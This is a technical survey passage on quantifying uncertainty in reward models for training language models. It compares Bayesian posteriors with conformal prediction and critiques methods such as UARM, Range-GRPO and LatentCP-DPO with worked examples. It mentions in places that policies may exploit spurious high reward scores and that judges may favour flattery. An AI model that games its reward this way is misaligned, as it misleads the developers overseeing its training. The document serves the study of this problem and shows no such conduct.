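Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, show that when no parameter value matches the process that produced the data, the posterior concentrates, under regularity conditions, on the value whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. If the model is correct, a 90% credible interval from a large sample contains the true value in about 90% of repeated samples. Under misspecification, the intervals are centred on the closest value but generally have the wrong width.

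Their example is a model that assumes measurements with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, a 90% credible interval for the mean contains it only 59% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.5, coverage is 99.9%. More measurements shrink the interval and the error at the same rate, so coverage stays the same.

Preference data can have the same problem. If each judge in the example makes ten comparisons, labels from the same judge tend to agree, so ten labels from one person carry less information than ten from different people. The usual posterior treats the labels as independent. Kleijn and van der Vaart's formula, applied to the two groups, gives a typical error 1.65 times what the posterior implies, and a 90% credible interval contains the pooled 70% only about 68% of the time. Conformal prediction can also be affected, because the examples are not exchangeable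 if the calibration labels come from a few judges and the next label comes from a new one.

A bad prior can do as much damage. Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, predicted disease progression for 442 diabetes patients with a Bayesian regression and aimed for 80% coverage. The credible intervals covered 78.5% of outcomes with a reasonable prior, but 49.2% with a prior that strongly favored very low noise. Split conformal prediction covered about 79% with either prior.

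Another result that Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that credible sets are unreliable is less damning. A breast cancer classifier's credible sets covered 98.9% of cases against a target of 80%, but when a classifier is right far more than 80% of the time, sets containing only its best guess already exceed the target. The conformal sets came close to 80% only because at least a sixth of them were empty, and a doctor would probably prefer the best guess to an empty set.

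### Checking posteriors against preference labels

A neural network's approximate posterior can be wrong for all these reasons, and the approximation can add errors of its own. The Laplace method describes the posterior around a single peak, and freezing the language model leaves out any uncertainty about the embedding. If the embedding doesn't encode that an answer is flattering, uncertainty about the weights can't make up for the missing information. Developers therefore have to test these estimates against held-out labels.

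*RewardUQ* trained the Bayesian last layer, the two ensembles and dropout on three preference datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on a separate benchmark. It counted a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses didn't overlap. Confident correct predictions raised a method's ranking score, and confident errors lowered it.

The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered most for these two methods, which keep the language model frozen. Both did much better when that model had already trained on 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. This fits the point that good uncertainty estimates for the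 last layer depend on embeddings that already capture what judges care about.

*RewardUQ* also measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error groups predictions by predicted preference probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the observed frequency. It was typically below 0.10, which still allows an average gap of almost ten percentage points. The second measure counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. The project page lists this error as below 0.04 in every configuration, but the paper describes a sharp spike for the ensemble of small networks on a 32-billion-parameter model.

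Good results on these measures are weaker evidence than they seem. Bounds of 0% and 100% would never be violated, so the second error is informative only alongside the width of the bounds. In the example with two groups of judges, a model that predicts 70% has a calibration error of zero because judges overall choose the worked example 70% of the time.

### Belief about this case or coverage over many

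The two approaches differ in what they measure as well as in what they assume.

| | Bayesian posterior | Split conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What is quantified | Uncertainty about the reward function, and so about any reward, margin or preference probability | The range of labels that the next judge may plausibly give |
| What is assumed | A prior and a model of how people choose | Exchangeable calibration and test examples |
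| In what sense the guarantee holds | The probabilities apply to this case, given these data, if the prior and the model are right | The set contains the label at least 1 − α of the time, averaged over calibration sets and cases, however bad the reward model |
| What comes out | A full distribution, with relative probabilities for all values | A set, with no probabilities for the values inside it |
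| What it costs | Approximate inference or several models, and work to check the assumptions | Human labels kept out of training, and very little computation |

Conformal prediction and a Bayesian posterior differ less in their assumptions when the target is the latent reward. Nobody observes latent rewards, so a developer can't compute errors on them for calibration. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) extends conformal prediction to hidden quantities without a prior, but its method requires a known model of how each hidden value produces the observed responses. For rewards, this requires an assumption about how judges choose, as a Bayesian posterior does.

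Bayesians object that conformal coverage isn't the probability a user needs. The physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined an astronaut about to leave for Mars, who would take little comfort from a confidence statement about the average life of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft. The astronaut wants to know the probability that this spacecraft will last. A developer likewise has one calibration set and one response whose reward may be wrong. The 90% coverage is an average over other responses and over calibration sets that nobody collected, so the developer can't tell from it how far to trust this score.

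Frequentists answer that a probability for this case is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the assumptions of Bayesian predictors as often unverifiable or incorrect, and in the diabetes example an 80% interval contained the true value less than half the time. Anyone can test a claim about average coverage by collecting new labels and counting the misses. Vovk's impossibility result strengthens the frequentist answer, since no method can give useful coverage guarantees for each individual response without further assumptions, which the Bayesian supplies. Jaynes was right about what the astronaut wants to know, but the calibration data alone can't provide it.

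### Combining the two

A developer can use the posterior's standard deviation as u(x) in the scaled conformal intervals f(x) ± q̂·u(x). Calibration then sets the multiple q̂, which also checks the posterior. If the errors are normally distributed and u(x) is right, q̂ should be about 1.64 for 90% coverage. A value of 3.3 would mean that the standard deviations are about half the correct size.

Scaling by u(x) only works well if u(x) includes the judges' disagreement. Suppose the posterior standard deviation of the reward is 0.1 for one response and 0.5 for another, and judges' ratings vary around the reward with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error is only 11% larger for the second response, but scaling by the posterior standard deviation alone makes its interval five times as wide. The developer can avoid this by using the standard deviation of the predicted rating, which includes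 both the uncertainty about the reward and the judges' disagreement.

Another option is to use the whole predicted distribution, replacing the unknown true density in the optimal score with the Bayesian model's density. The prediction set then contains every label whose predicted density exceeds a threshold set by calibration. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, do this without a separate calibration set. They reweight posterior samples for each candidate label instead of refitting the model. In their diabetes experiment, interval widths varied less than half as much between random splits of the data as they did with split conformal prediction, but calibration took about 8 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for split conformal prediction.

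Density-based sets can also have gaps. When outcomes formed two separate clusters, Wu and colleagues reduced the average size of the prediction sets from 4.82 to 2.07 by leaving out the space between the clusters. If half the judges rate a joke 2 and half rate it 6, such a set could contain 2 and 6 but not 4. The developer would learn more about the disagreement from that set than from an interval from 2 to 6.

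In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) derive conformal prediction from Bayesian reasoning. Bayesian quadrature treats an integral as uncertain when the function is known only at a few points. The integral here is the expected loss on a new case, which equals the area under the curve that gives the loss at each percentile. The n calibration losses are points on this curve, but their exact percentiles are unknown. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, their percentiles divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁, which follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution. Every such division is therefore equally likely, whatever the distribution of the losses.

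To avoid choosing a prior for the curve, Snell and Griffiths assume the worst and give each gap the larger of the losses at its two ends. The expected loss is then at most

L⁺ = U₁·ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙ·ℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁·B,

where ℓ₍₁₎ to ℓ₍ₙ₎ are the calibration losses in increasing order and B is the largest possible loss. Each gap averages 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is the sum of the losses plus B, divided by n + 1. Conformal risk control keeps exactly this quantity below α. It therefore uses only the mean of a distribution that contains more information.

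When the calibration set is small, the spread of L⁺ matters as well as its mean. With 19 calibration cases and one miss, the mean of L⁺ is 10%, so the threshold passes the usual test, but the probability that L⁺ is at most 10% is only 58%. To raise that probability to 95%, the developer would need at least 29 calibration cases, even with no misses. For simple misses, L⁺ has the same Beta distribution that describes how miscoverage varies between calibration sets, so the Bayesian and frequentist calculations agree on this point.

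In a simulation with ten calibration cases and a target loss of 0.4, conformal risk control kept the average loss at 0.34 but exceeded the target in 20.92% of trials. Requiring 95% probability for L⁺ reduced this to 0.11%, far below the 5% allowed, and lowered the average loss to 0.18, because the bound has to hold for every possible prior. The requirement was less conservative in an image-labelling task with 1,000 calibration cases, where it reduced the share of trials above the target from 43.76% to 5.11% and increased the average prediction set only from 2.93 labels to 3.04.

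This answers part of Jaynes's objection because the probability now refers to the calibration set the developer actually has. But the probability still describes the average loss over future cases, not the loss on a particular response. It is also valid only if those cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration data.

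## Attaching conformal intervals to a model of human ratings

Ratings are the easiest human judgements to combine with conformal prediction, because the developer can measure a reward model's errors on them directly. Deciding how to use the intervals is harder, because reinforcement learning requires a single number per response and an interval gives a lower and an upper bound.

### A reward model with calibrated quantiles

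Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), which Pan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, builds the intervals into the reward model and then uses their widths in training. For each response, the model predicts several quantiles of the rating and uses the median as the score. The quantiles divide the range of likely ratings into K blocks, each with a predicted probability of 1/K. The blocks are narrower where the model predicts that judges' ratings will cluster.

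The nonconformity score is the smallest number of neighbouring blocks needed to include the judge's actual rating. The usual rank rule then sets a threshold m̂ from the calibration scores, and a new response gets an interval of m̂ blocks. With K = 20 and perfect quantiles, 18 blocks would give 90% coverage. If the model is overconfident, calibration might raise this to 19.

Every response gets the same number of blocks, but the interval's width varies by response. An extra block adds more to the interval where the model already expects a wide spread, whereas conformalised quantile regression corrects every interval by the same number of points. The correction is coarse, because with K = 20 each block changes the predicted coverage by five percentage points.

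The guarantee is the usual marginal one. Pan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, coverage comes close to the target for almost every individual response, provided the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones. Vovk's impossibility result means they need some such condition. A reward model is most likely to meet it for the kinds of responses that were common in its training data.

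### From width to training weight

UARM uses the intervals in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

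Pan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this procedure with a group of four responses. One good response scores 8, but an atypical response gets a spurious score of 20, which raises the average above 8. Training then makes the good response less likely.

To prevent this, UARM treats the width of each interval as a measure of noise in the reward. It sets the noise's standard deviation to

σ_noise,i = widthᵢ / z,

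where z is 1.645 for 90% intervals. It then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, and treats the remainder as genuine differences in quality, σ²_signal. If the remainder is negative, a tiny positive number replaces it. The new advantage is

Aᵢ = [σ²_signal / (σ²_signal + σ²_noise,i)] · (rᵢ − μ) / σ_signal,

where μ is the group's ordinary average. The factor in square brackets is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

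Suppose the other two responses score 5 and 3, and the outlier's interval is 16 points wide while the others are 2 points wide. The average score is 9, and the advantages are as follows.

| Score | Interval width | GRPO advantage | UARM advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (good) | 2 | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.61 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.91 | −1.29 |
| 20 (outlier) | 16 | +1.67 | +0.42 |

UARM reduces the outlier's advantage by three quarters, but the outlier is still the only response that training makes more likely. The good response does slightly worse than before. Its narrow interval gives it almost full weight, and its score is still below an average that includes the outlier.

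*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh et al., 2026) proves that this limitation is general. UARM multiplies each advantage by a positive number, so it can change the size of an advantage but never its sign. The paper's method instead compares responses in pairs and weights each comparison by λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the half-widths of the two intervals and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the good response in the example gets a positive advantage, because it beats two responses with narrow intervals and its loss to the outlier gets little weight, since the outlier's interval is so wide. The outlier still gets the largest advantage.

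UARM's noise formula also overestimates the standard deviation of normally distributed ratings by a factor of two. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, but that width is 3.29 standard deviations, 1.645 on each side of the centre. The estimated variance is therefore four times the true variance. With the correct divisor of 3.29, the outlier's advantage in the example would be 1.10 instead of 0.42, so much of UARM's conservatism comes from this error.

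The overestimate can also stop learning. If the outlier's interval were wider than about 21 points, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the group's scores. The estimated signal and all four advantages would then be almost zero, so the policy would learn almost nothing, even from the three responses with reliable scores. With the correct divisor, this would happen only if the interval were wider than about 43 points.

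### What the width measures

Correcting the divisor would leave a more basic problem. The noise that matters in training is the gap between the model's score and the reward the response deserves. But the interval covers the next judge's rating, so its width reflects disagreement among judges as well as the model's error.

Suppose judges' ratings of a joke have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the model, which was trained on many similar jokes, typically predicts the average rating to within 0.2. For an unfamiliar kind of answer, the judges' standard deviation is only 0.5, but the model's prediction of the average is typically off by 1. The next rating has a standard deviation of about 1.5 around the prediction for the joke and 1.1 for the unfamiliar answer, so UARM gives the joke less weight, even though the model's prediction of its average rating is five times as accurate. A policy trained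 this way would learn least from the responses that divide judges, however accurately the model predicted their average ratings.

Too narrow an interval is more dangerous for reward hacking than too wide a one. The same network produces the score and the width, and it may predict a narrow range of ratings for a response unlike its training data. Calibration can't fix this, because it chooses the same number of blocks for every response. UARM weakens the outlier in the example only if the network happens to give it a wide interval.

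One remedy is to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the randomness in human preferences from a predicted distribution, and the uncertainty in the model itself from disagreement among several models. The second estimate is closer to what UARM's formula requires, although models can agree and still be wrong.

Another remedy is to have several judges rate each response and to train and calibrate on their averages. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 around the judges' average, and the model's error in predicting that average has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval is ±1.84 for a single rating and ±1.26 for the average of three. For the average of very many ratings, it approaches ±0.82, which reflects only the model's error. Collecting more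 ratings per response means the same budget covers fewer responses.

### How well UARM works

Pan and colleagues tested UARM on helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, an AI judge's overall scores from UltraFeedback, and harm severity ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF. They held out 20% of each training set for calibration and set a target miscoverage of 10%. They then used each method to select the half of the test responses with the most confident predictions. For that half, the table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the model's predictions explain.

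| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM came first each time, but its lead over the best competitor was small, and the results have no error bars. They also measure only how well a method ranks responses by uncertainty. If every interval were half as wide, the ranking and R² would stay the same, but coverage would drop far below 90%. Pan and colleagues report no coverage figures alongside these results, so the experiment doesn't test the property that conformal prediction guarantees.

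R² is also an awkward way to compare methods that select different responses, because it rises when the ratings in the selected half vary more. On HelpSteer, a method called TorchNaut had a larger mean squared error than dropout (0.499 against 0.437) but a much higher R² (0.527 against 0.369). The squared errors are better evidence for UARM, which had the lowest on all three datasets, although the best competitor came close on HelpSteer (0.396 against 0.387).

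In their abstract, Pan and colleagues claim that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy, but they report results only for the reward model and leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Lee and colleagues trained policies with UARM to compare it with their own method, Range-GRPO. In their first experiment, a small language model learned to pick the best of several candidates, and every method used intervals built the same way. The intervals covered 93% to 94% of the true rewards during training, against a target of 90%. The policy trained with UARM picked the best candidate 20.4% of the time, compared with 24.0% for plain GRPO, which used the midpoints and ignored the widths, and 39.4% for Range-GRPO. There was no sign that UARM's weights helped, though with only three runs per method, the gap between UARM and plain GRPO could be due to chance.

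Lee and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 mathematics prompts with known answers and 1,024 prompts from other subjects without known answers. UARM averaged 39.1% on mathematics tests and 50.0% on the other tests, while Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% and 56.6%. UARM had no clear advantage over a method based on the model's own certainty, which averaged 38.6% and 51.9%. Lee and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and the rewards in this experiment depended on correct answers rather than human ratings. Neither experiment shows whether UARM prevents a policy from exploiting a model of human judgement.

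### Intervals for language models used as judges

A language model prompted to rate responses can also serve as a reward model. Its ratings cost little, but a developer relying on them needs to know how far they are from the ratings people would give. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built conformal intervals for the human rating from a single run of the judge model. It predicted the human rating from the log-probabilities that the judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5. These contain information missing from the judge's final answer, since a judge that answers 4 may have given 3 almost the same probability.

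They tested nine conformal methods with three judges, randomly splitting each dataset into calibration and test halves 30 times. One dataset, SummEval, has 1,600 summaries that three people rated on four qualities. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a method called R2CCP, the intervals for factual consistency averaged 0.69 points wide and covered 90.9% of the human ratings. For coherence, coverage was similar (89.6%), but the intervals averaged 2.62 points wide, about two thirds of the scale. The judge therefore gave fairly precise information about factual consistency but very little about coherence.

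On four reasoning datasets with about 200 examples each, most methods missed the 90% coverage target. With GPT-4o mini, R2CCP covered about 85% of the ratings, and a method called CHR covered between 69% and 79%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small for good calibration, but size can't be the whole explanation, because a small calibration set doesn't lower average coverage in split conformal prediction. Some of the methods may have used the same examples for fitting and calibration.

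Sheng and colleagues' main repair relies on ratings being discrete. On a whole-number scale, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, but moving its ends outward adds the ratings 2 and 4. Their human ratings were often averages of three scores, so the possible values were a third of a point apart.

This adjustment raised coverage almost everywhere. In one case with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, coverage rose from 86.0% to 95.5% while the average width stayed at 1.91 points. Many of the missed ratings had been just outside the intervals. On a finer scale, moving an end to the next possible value would add less coverage. Even after the adjustment, CHR covered only 79% to 83% of the reasoning ratings with GPT-4o mini.

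The midpoint of the interval can replace the judge's own rating. For fluency, this cut GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44, because calibration removed a large systematic error. The rank correlation with human ratings improved much less, from 0.22 to about 0.33, and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities, already achieved 0.32. Since a constant error doesn't affect optimisation, the drop in squared error is weak evidence of how much better the midpoint would be as a reward.

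Different judges also give different intervals. Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines them by averaging their lower and upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have been more reliable. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so Liu calibrates it again on a separate 10% of the data. For the reasoning datasets, that is only about 20 cases, so coverage would vary across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

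### Weighting answers by their reliability

Conformal prediction can also affect training before there is a reward model. In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a preference label is only as trustworthy as the two answers it compares. They measure how typical each answer is of the language model that generated it. If the model's probabilities are available, the nonconformity score is −log p(y | x), which is high for improbable answers. Otherwise, they sample several answers and give a lower score to those that occur often or resemble the most frequent one.

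They build two prediction sets from these scores, one with 80% coverage and one with 50%. Each set has a reliability value based on its threshold. If both answers in a preference pair belong to the same set, the pair's weight is that set's value. If they belong to different sets, its weight is the average of the two values. The weight multiplies the pair's loss, either when training a reward model or when training the policy directly on the preferences.

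Chen and colleagues tested this with three language models, three datasets and both kinds of training. GPT-4o graded the results on a 100-point scale, and the weighted version scored higher than ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.62 points. This consistency suggests that the effect is real, but it is small, and the scores came from another model rather than from human raters.

The coverage guarantee concerns how often a set contains a correct answer, so it provides little evidence that these weights indicate whether a judge's preference is informative, as they are supposed to. A judge may easily and correctly prefer one of two bad answers, and the model would still learn from that label what to avoid. The term −log p(y | x) also grows with every word, so long answers look less reliable unless the developer corrects for length.

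Chen and colleagues regard the set with higher coverage as more reliable, which is also doubtful. That set contains a correct answer more often because it includes less typical answers. When both sets use the same score, the 50% set lies inside the 80% set and contains the more typical answers, so being in the larger set is weaker evidence that an individual answer is reliable.

### From a rating to the intended value

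A perfectly calibrated interval for a rating may still miss the value the developer cares about, such as how helpful a response really is, because ratings are noisy measurements of that value. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) examines when an interval calibrated on noisy labels still covers the noise-free value at the target rate.

Random noise in the labels usually does not reduce coverage of the true value. It spreads the labels out, which increases the calibration errors and raises the threshold, so the intervals become wider than necessary to cover the true value. Einbinder and colleagues prove this for conformalised quantile regression when the noise and the true value are independent, both have symmetric, single-peaked distributions, and the predicted quantiles lie on the correct sides of the median.

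They also tested it on photographs that about 200 people had rated for beauty on a scale from 1 to 10. They trained and calibrated the model on averages of ten randomly chosen ratings, and treated the average of all the ratings as the true value. The resulting intervals contained the true value more than 90% of the time. But this experiment only includes the noise from having few raters. If all 200 people shared a bias, the average of all their ratings would have it too.

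The extra width can be large. Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, predicted people's ages from X-rays and added random errors to the calibration labels, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. On chest X-rays, coverage of the true age rose from 90% to 96%, and the intervals became 64% wider.

Noise can also reduce coverage, as *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows for predicted categories. In Einbinder and colleagues' simulations with numerical labels, intervals covered too few true values when the noise pushed all labels upward or pulled them towards the average. They consider a correction unnecessary except in pathological cases, but both patterns are plausible for human ratings. Judges who like flattery will overrate flattering responses, and those who avoid the ends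 of a scale will pull their ratings towards the middle.

A bias shared by all judges can be large without affecting the measured coverage. Suppose the value of a response varies around its predictable part with a standard deviation of 0.6, and judges add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The ratings then vary around the predictable part with a standard deviation of 1, and a 90% interval is ±1.645. If judges have no bias, this interval covers the true value 99% of the time. If they overrate every response by one point, the reward model learns this bias, and coverage of the true value falls to 86%. With a two-point bias, it falls to 28%. The interval covers 90% of new ratings in all three cases, so a test on held-out ratings would not detect the bias.

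Einbinder and colleagues found that the upward bias no longer caused undercoverage when they trained the model on clean labels and used the biased ones only for calibration. Because the model didn't share the bias, the bias appeared as calibration errors and widened the intervals. A reward model normally lacks this protection, because its training and calibration ratings come from the same kind of judges.

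Without assumptions about the noise, the guaranteed coverage of the true value is only the coverage of the ratings minus the share of ratings that differ from the true value. If 30% of ratings are wrong, an interval that covers 90% of ratings is guaranteed to cover the true value only 60% of the time, even if most of the wrong ratings are off by a single point.

Cohen and colleagues do better by assuming a known noise distribution. Their method uses the noisy labels to estimate how often intervals of a given width would cover the true values, then narrows the intervals until the estimate reaches the target. On the chest X-rays, this lowered coverage from 96% to 90.6% and removed about three quarters of the extra length. They also propose estimating the amount of noise from the cases with the smallest predicted variance, assuming that the true value is almost certain in those cases.

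A developer could measure the random noise in human ratings more directly by asking several judges to rate the same responses. Repeated ratings would not reveal a bias that the judges share. To detect a shared bias, the developer needs labels from a better source, such as experts who check a response's claims before rating it. If the experts rate a random sample of the responses, the developer can calibrate on their ratings instead, and the interval will cover the next expert rating at the target rate. This works even if the reward model was trained on biased ratings, because the bias then counts as part of the model's error.

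## From observed choices to sets of hidden rewards

Nobody observes latent rewards, and even an expert's rating is only a better-informed judgement of the response. A developer who wants a set of plausible rewards therefore has to assume something about how rewards lead to judgements or decisions.

A set of plausible labels is a poor substitute for a set of plausible hidden rewards. When a judge compares responses A and B, the prediction set for the judge's choice can only be empty, contain one response, or contain both. Where judges often disagree, most sets must contain both responses to reach 90% coverage.

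In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on human comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset and built 90% prediction sets for new labels. The sets contained 1.67 labels on average, so about two thirds of them contained both responses. The judge's choice fell outside the set for 11.75% of pairs. All of these misses came from the sets with one response, which matched the judge's choice only about 65% of the time. A set with both responses is also the same whether judges split evenly, which implies no difference in reward, or 85% of them choose A, which implies a large one.

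### Working backwards from the response

LatentCP, the method Zheng and colleagues propose for hidden quantities, starts from a prediction set for the observable response and works backwards. It requires a forward model, which gives the probability of each response for every possible latent value. For preference labels, this could be the Bradley–Terry model. The developer chooses a miscoverage level α for the latent value and a smaller level γ for the response, then takes three steps.

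1. Build an ordinary conformal prediction set for the response, with coverage 1 − γ.
2. For each candidate latent value, use the forward model to compute the probability that a response would fall inside this set.
3. Keep the candidate if that probability is at least 1 − γ/α.

With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a value stays in the latent set if at least 80% of responses under that value would fall inside the 98% prediction set.

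The coverage guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. For a new case, let R be the probability, given the true latent value, that the response falls outside the prediction set. R differs between cases, but its average is the miscoverage of the prediction set, which is at most γ. The method drops the true latent value only if R exceeds γ/α. This happens in at most a fraction α of cases, because otherwise these cases alone would raise the average of R above γ. In the example, if R exceeded 20% in more than a tenth of cases, its average would exceed 2%. The latent set therefore contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α.

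The proof assumes that the forward model is correct and that the calibration cases and the new case, including their hidden values, are exchangeable. It doesn't use the distribution of hidden values, so the developer needs no prior. A Bayesian who has not yet seen a label for the new case would depend entirely on that distribution.

The sets are wider without a prior. Suppose latent rewards vary around the reward model's predictions with a standard deviation of 0.6, and judges add noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. If both are normally distributed, the 98% interval for a rating is the prediction ±2.33. If a latent reward were 1.65 points above the prediction, 80% of ratings would still fall inside this interval, so the latent set is the prediction ±1.65. Someone who knew how latent rewards were distributed could use ±0.99.

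The width also depends on γ. A smaller γ widens the interval for ratings but sets a stricter test for each latent reward. In the example, the latent interval is ±1.96 for γ = 0.05 and ±1.55 for γ = 0.01. It can't be narrower than about ±1.42 for any γ, and very small values of γ require many calibration cases (at least 999 for γ = 0.001). Zheng and colleagues choose γ on a separate tuning sample because the proof requires that γ not depend on the calibration data.

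They also show how to combine several values of γ. For each candidate, they take the probability of a response outside the prediction set at each level, divide it by that level's γ, and average the results. They keep the candidate if the average is at most 1/α. Intersecting the latent sets would not be valid, because each set misses the true value in different cases and these errors can add up. In an example constructed to show the benefit, combining levels made the latent set 28% smaller than the best single level could. In simulations with normal, count and yes-or-no responses, the best combination was a single level, so developers working with preference labels may gain little from combining.

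### How well LatentCP covers hidden values

Zheng and colleagues tested LatentCP in eight simulated settings with known latent values, and every version of the method reached the 90% coverage target. The comparison method, empirical Bayes, estimates the prior over latent values from the data. It gave small sets when its assumptions suited the problem but often fell short of 90% coverage when they didn't.

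In one of the difficult settings, the response is the square of the latent value plus noise, so a value and its negative produce the same responses. LatentCP always keeps both values or drops both. A method that searches for the most likely region may find only one of them. Another competing method estimated a latent value from each response and then calibrated on these estimates as if they were true labels. It also undercovered often, because it had to pick one value where several fitted.

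These results are strong evidence of the effects of a wrong prior. The empirical-Bayes method used normal distributions in the continuous settings, while the true latent values often formed separate clusters. But the results don't test LatentCP's main assumption, that the forward model is correct, because LatentCP received the correct model every time.

Nobody can run the same check on real data. Zheng and colleagues also applied LatentCP to 1,689 California wildfires to estimate the underlying rate of fires in each area. Their prediction sets for the number of fires covered 99.2% of the observed counts, against a target of 97.2%. They could not report coverage for the underlying rates, which remain hidden. A developer who used LatentCP on rewards could likewise count misses only for the labels.

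### From preference labels to reward margins

Liu and colleagues apply this construction to preference labels in their method, LatentCP-DPO. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. A known formula gives the best policy for a reward under a KL penalty, and DPO inverts it to get the reward from the policy. DPO treats β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward of response y to prompt x and adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the labels under the Bradley–Terry model.

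The developer first trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled pairs. On the calibration pairs, the nonconformity score is −log of the probability that the pilot gives to the judge's actual choice. The usual rank rule then produces a label set for each new pair, with coverage 1 − γ. If the set contains only A, the latent set consists of all rewards for which a judge would prefer A with probability at least 1 − γ/α. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means

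r(A) − r(B) ≥ log((α − γ)/γ).

If the set contains only B, the same bound holds with A and B exchanged. If it contains both responses, LatentCP keeps every margin, since every possible label is in the set. If it is empty, no margin passes the test, so Liu and colleagues keep them all as a precaution. When the label set contains only A, LatentCP never sets an upper limit on how much better A is.

The bound depends heavily on the two levels. The table shows what a set containing only A implies for several pairs of levels. The last column gives the largest possible miscoverage of the reward margin if the preference model is off by two percentage points on average.

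| α | γ | Lowest probability of preferring A | Lowest margin for A | Miscoverage limit with a 2-point model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% | 2.20 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% | 1.39 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 87% | 1.87 | 45% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 67% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 33% | −0.69 | 33% |

The order of the two responses is settled only if γ is less than half of α. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20 in their main experiments on rankings, so a label set containing only A would still allow B to have the higher reward.

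The last column comes from a more general version of the coverage proof. Let Δ be the average total variation distance between judges' actual choice probabilities and the model's, given the true rewards. For two responses, Δ is the average absolute gap between the actual and modelled probabilities of preferring one response to the other. The average of R can then be as high as γ + Δ, while the cut-off stays at γ/α, so the miscoverage is at most α(1 + Δ/γ). With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, a Δ of 0.02 doubles this limit from 10% to 20%. At a fixed α, a smaller γ gives a stronger bound on the margin but makes the guarantee more sensitive to errors in the preference model.

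Whether the Bradley–Terry model is wrong depends partly on what the developer means by reward. For a single pair, the model can't be wrong if the margin is defined as the log odds that judges prefer A. But if the margin is meant to measure how much better A really is, any bias in the judges counts as an error in the model. Suppose that in a tenth of all pairs, flattery leads judges to choose one of two equally good responses 73% of the time. Then Δ is 0.023, and the limit rises from 10% to about 22%. If all pairs had this bias, the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing.

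Liu and colleagues simulated milder errors. They assigned known rewards to responses from Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses, generated rankings from these rewards, and swapped two neighbouring responses in up to 10% of the rankings. With α = 0.30, the guarantee required only 70% coverage of the rewards, but actual coverage was 97.5% without swaps and 98.0% with swaps in 10% of rankings. Markov's inequality is often loose, which leaves some room for error. But random swaps act like noise, and they made the prediction sets larger. A shared preference for flattery would shift the labels in one direction without making them less predictable.

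Another weakness is that the guarantee averages over pairs with very different sets. A latent set that allows every margin always contains the true one, so all misses fall on pairs whose label set contains a single response. If these pairs make up a third of the total, up to 30% of the bounds on their margins can be wrong at α = 0.10, and up to 90% at α = 0.30.

LatentCP also makes little use of repeated labels. If 95% of 10,000 judges prefer A, a posterior would put the preference probability very close to 95%. With γ = 0.02, the label set still has to contain both responses, so LatentCP allows every possible margin. It assumes the hidden value may change between cases, so it doesn't pool the labels to learn a fixed margin. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per pair, so less information is lost this way, but a posterior can also combine evidence from similar pairs.

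### Training a policy on uncertain margins

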